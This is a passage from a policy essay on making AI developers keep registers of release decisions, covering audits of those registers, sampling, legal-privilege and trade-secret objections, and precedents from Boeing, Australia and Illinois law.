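| Nobody makes a record | Boeing's checks before an aircraft moves to the next position | The deployment system refuses any version without a decision number | Weak to moderate: Boeing's earlier written rule failed, and nobody has measured the new checks |
| No list covers all the records | Australia's central register of Cabinet records | A decision register and an index of stores | Weak: no comparison with a similar agency that had no register |
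| A list leaves out some records | Tracing from letters, invoices or physical parts | Tracing from deployment logs and customer bills | Strong for finding gaps: it worked in Australian audits, at GM and at OpenAI |
| Busy staff don't file messages | Automatic capture of senior officials' email | Automatic archiving of approvers' email and chat | Weak: no published figure for how much it saves |
| Staff use private messaging services | Fines, and a duty to copy messages to an official account | A ban on private channels for approvals, with the same copying rule | Weak: the fines show that the problem was common, not that it has declined |
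| Systems delete records automatically | Legal holds | A hold that starts with every serious alert or exception | Mixed: holds often come late, and employees may ignore them |
| The company decides what is relevant | Compulsory production | A contract that lets the auditor inspect disputed documents | Strong for existing records, none for lost ones |
| Legal privilege covers the file | Privilege logs and neutral reviewers | Separate files for decisions and legal advice | Moderate: courts use both routinely, but candid views may still go only to lawyers |
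| A search misses documents | Elusion samples | A random sample of unreturned messages, chosen by the auditor | Strong for measuring the loss, weak for finding one crucial memo |
| A company overstates its own compliance | Outside inspection | An annual independent audit, as in Illinois | Moderate: inspectors find errors, but some agencies repeat them years later |

### Objections to keeping and showing these records

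Developers may object that these measures cost too much and slow them down. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level-one audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000, a level-two audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The register is far cheaper because it takes little staff time. If an entry takes half an hour, recording 12 releases a year takes six hours. Recording all 177 versions of Canada's ArriveCAN app would have taken less than 90 hours over two and a half years.

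Delay is a more serious concern than money, because a system that blocks every unapproved version could make users less safe when a company needs to fix a dangerous fault within minutes. The company could let a named person authorise an emergency release if that person completes the entry within a day. The auditor should count these emergencies, because a company that declares one every week has in effect stopped blocking unapproved versions.

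Developers also worry about trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues explain that even ordinary access to a model can help someone copy it or extract its training data. An auditor who wants to know who approved a release needs much less access. She needs the test results and the reasoning, but rarely the model's weights or training methods.

For sensitive documents, the company can set up a reading room on its own premises. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the "clean rooms" used in mergers, where a small team can read a competitor's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. The Illinois law allows developers to require on-site review.

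But a ban on notes would make the audit much less reliable. The same law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and an auditor who relies on her memory can't produce the kind of file that the PCAOB expects. A better arrangement is for her notes to stay in a locked file at the company, available to her and to anyone who later reviews her work. She could leave with only a list of the documents she read and their fingerprints. If the company later replaced one, the fingerprint would no longer match. (Very short documents need a random number added before hashing, or someone could guess the text by trying likely phrases.)

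Even a careful auditor adds to the risk of a leak. The index is also a valuable target for thieves because it lists which tests found dangerous abilities and where the results are. The company can reduce these risks by keeping its descriptions brief, recording who opens the index, and storing the most dangerous results separately.

Sampling limits the exposure further, because the auditor doesn't need to open every file. Suppose a register has 200 entries and the records behind 20 are seriously deficient. If she draws 25 entries at random, she has about a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20. The company should not choose the 25, and should not learn which ones she wants until shortly before she reads them. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single bad decision. If only one entry in 200 is deficient, she has a 12.5 per cent chance of drawing it. She should therefore read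 every exception and every entry with a dissent, and sample the rest.

Of the objections to keeping these records, legal exposure is probably the hardest to answer. A written objection to a release could become the most damaging evidence in a later lawsuit. In New York, where a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, a record of an improper exception may amount to a record of a violation. A cautious lawyer might well advise staff to discuss such matters by phone rather than in writing.

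Missing records also carry legal risks. All three state laws forbid large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, but excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company with a dated record of a real objection and a considered answer can prove good faith much more easily than one that relies on its executives' memories. Such a record won't help a company whose approver ignored a clear warning, but protecting that company is not a good reason to keep fewer records.

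Legislators could also protect some of the material from disclosure. A 2005 US law shields the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but not the patient's medical record. A similar law for AI could keep a company's later review of its mistakes out of lawsuits while leaving the original decision record open to investigators. Illinois already exempts auditors' working papers held by state officials from public-records requests, but someone suing the company can still ask a court for them.

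Finally, staff may write the register with the auditor in mind. Entries could become polite and complete but useless, because the real argument takes place in a private chat. Auditors can best protect themselves by comparing each sampled entry with records that people made for other reasons, such as test logs, edit histories and messages sent between the review and the release. The photograph of Boeing's door plug was one such record.

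The auditor can also look for patterns in the register. If all 12 entries in a year record no dissent, she can privately interview a few randomly chosen engineers to help find out whether the staff really agreed every time. If one of them describes an objection missing from the register, she has a specific entry to question and a date from which to start searching the chat.
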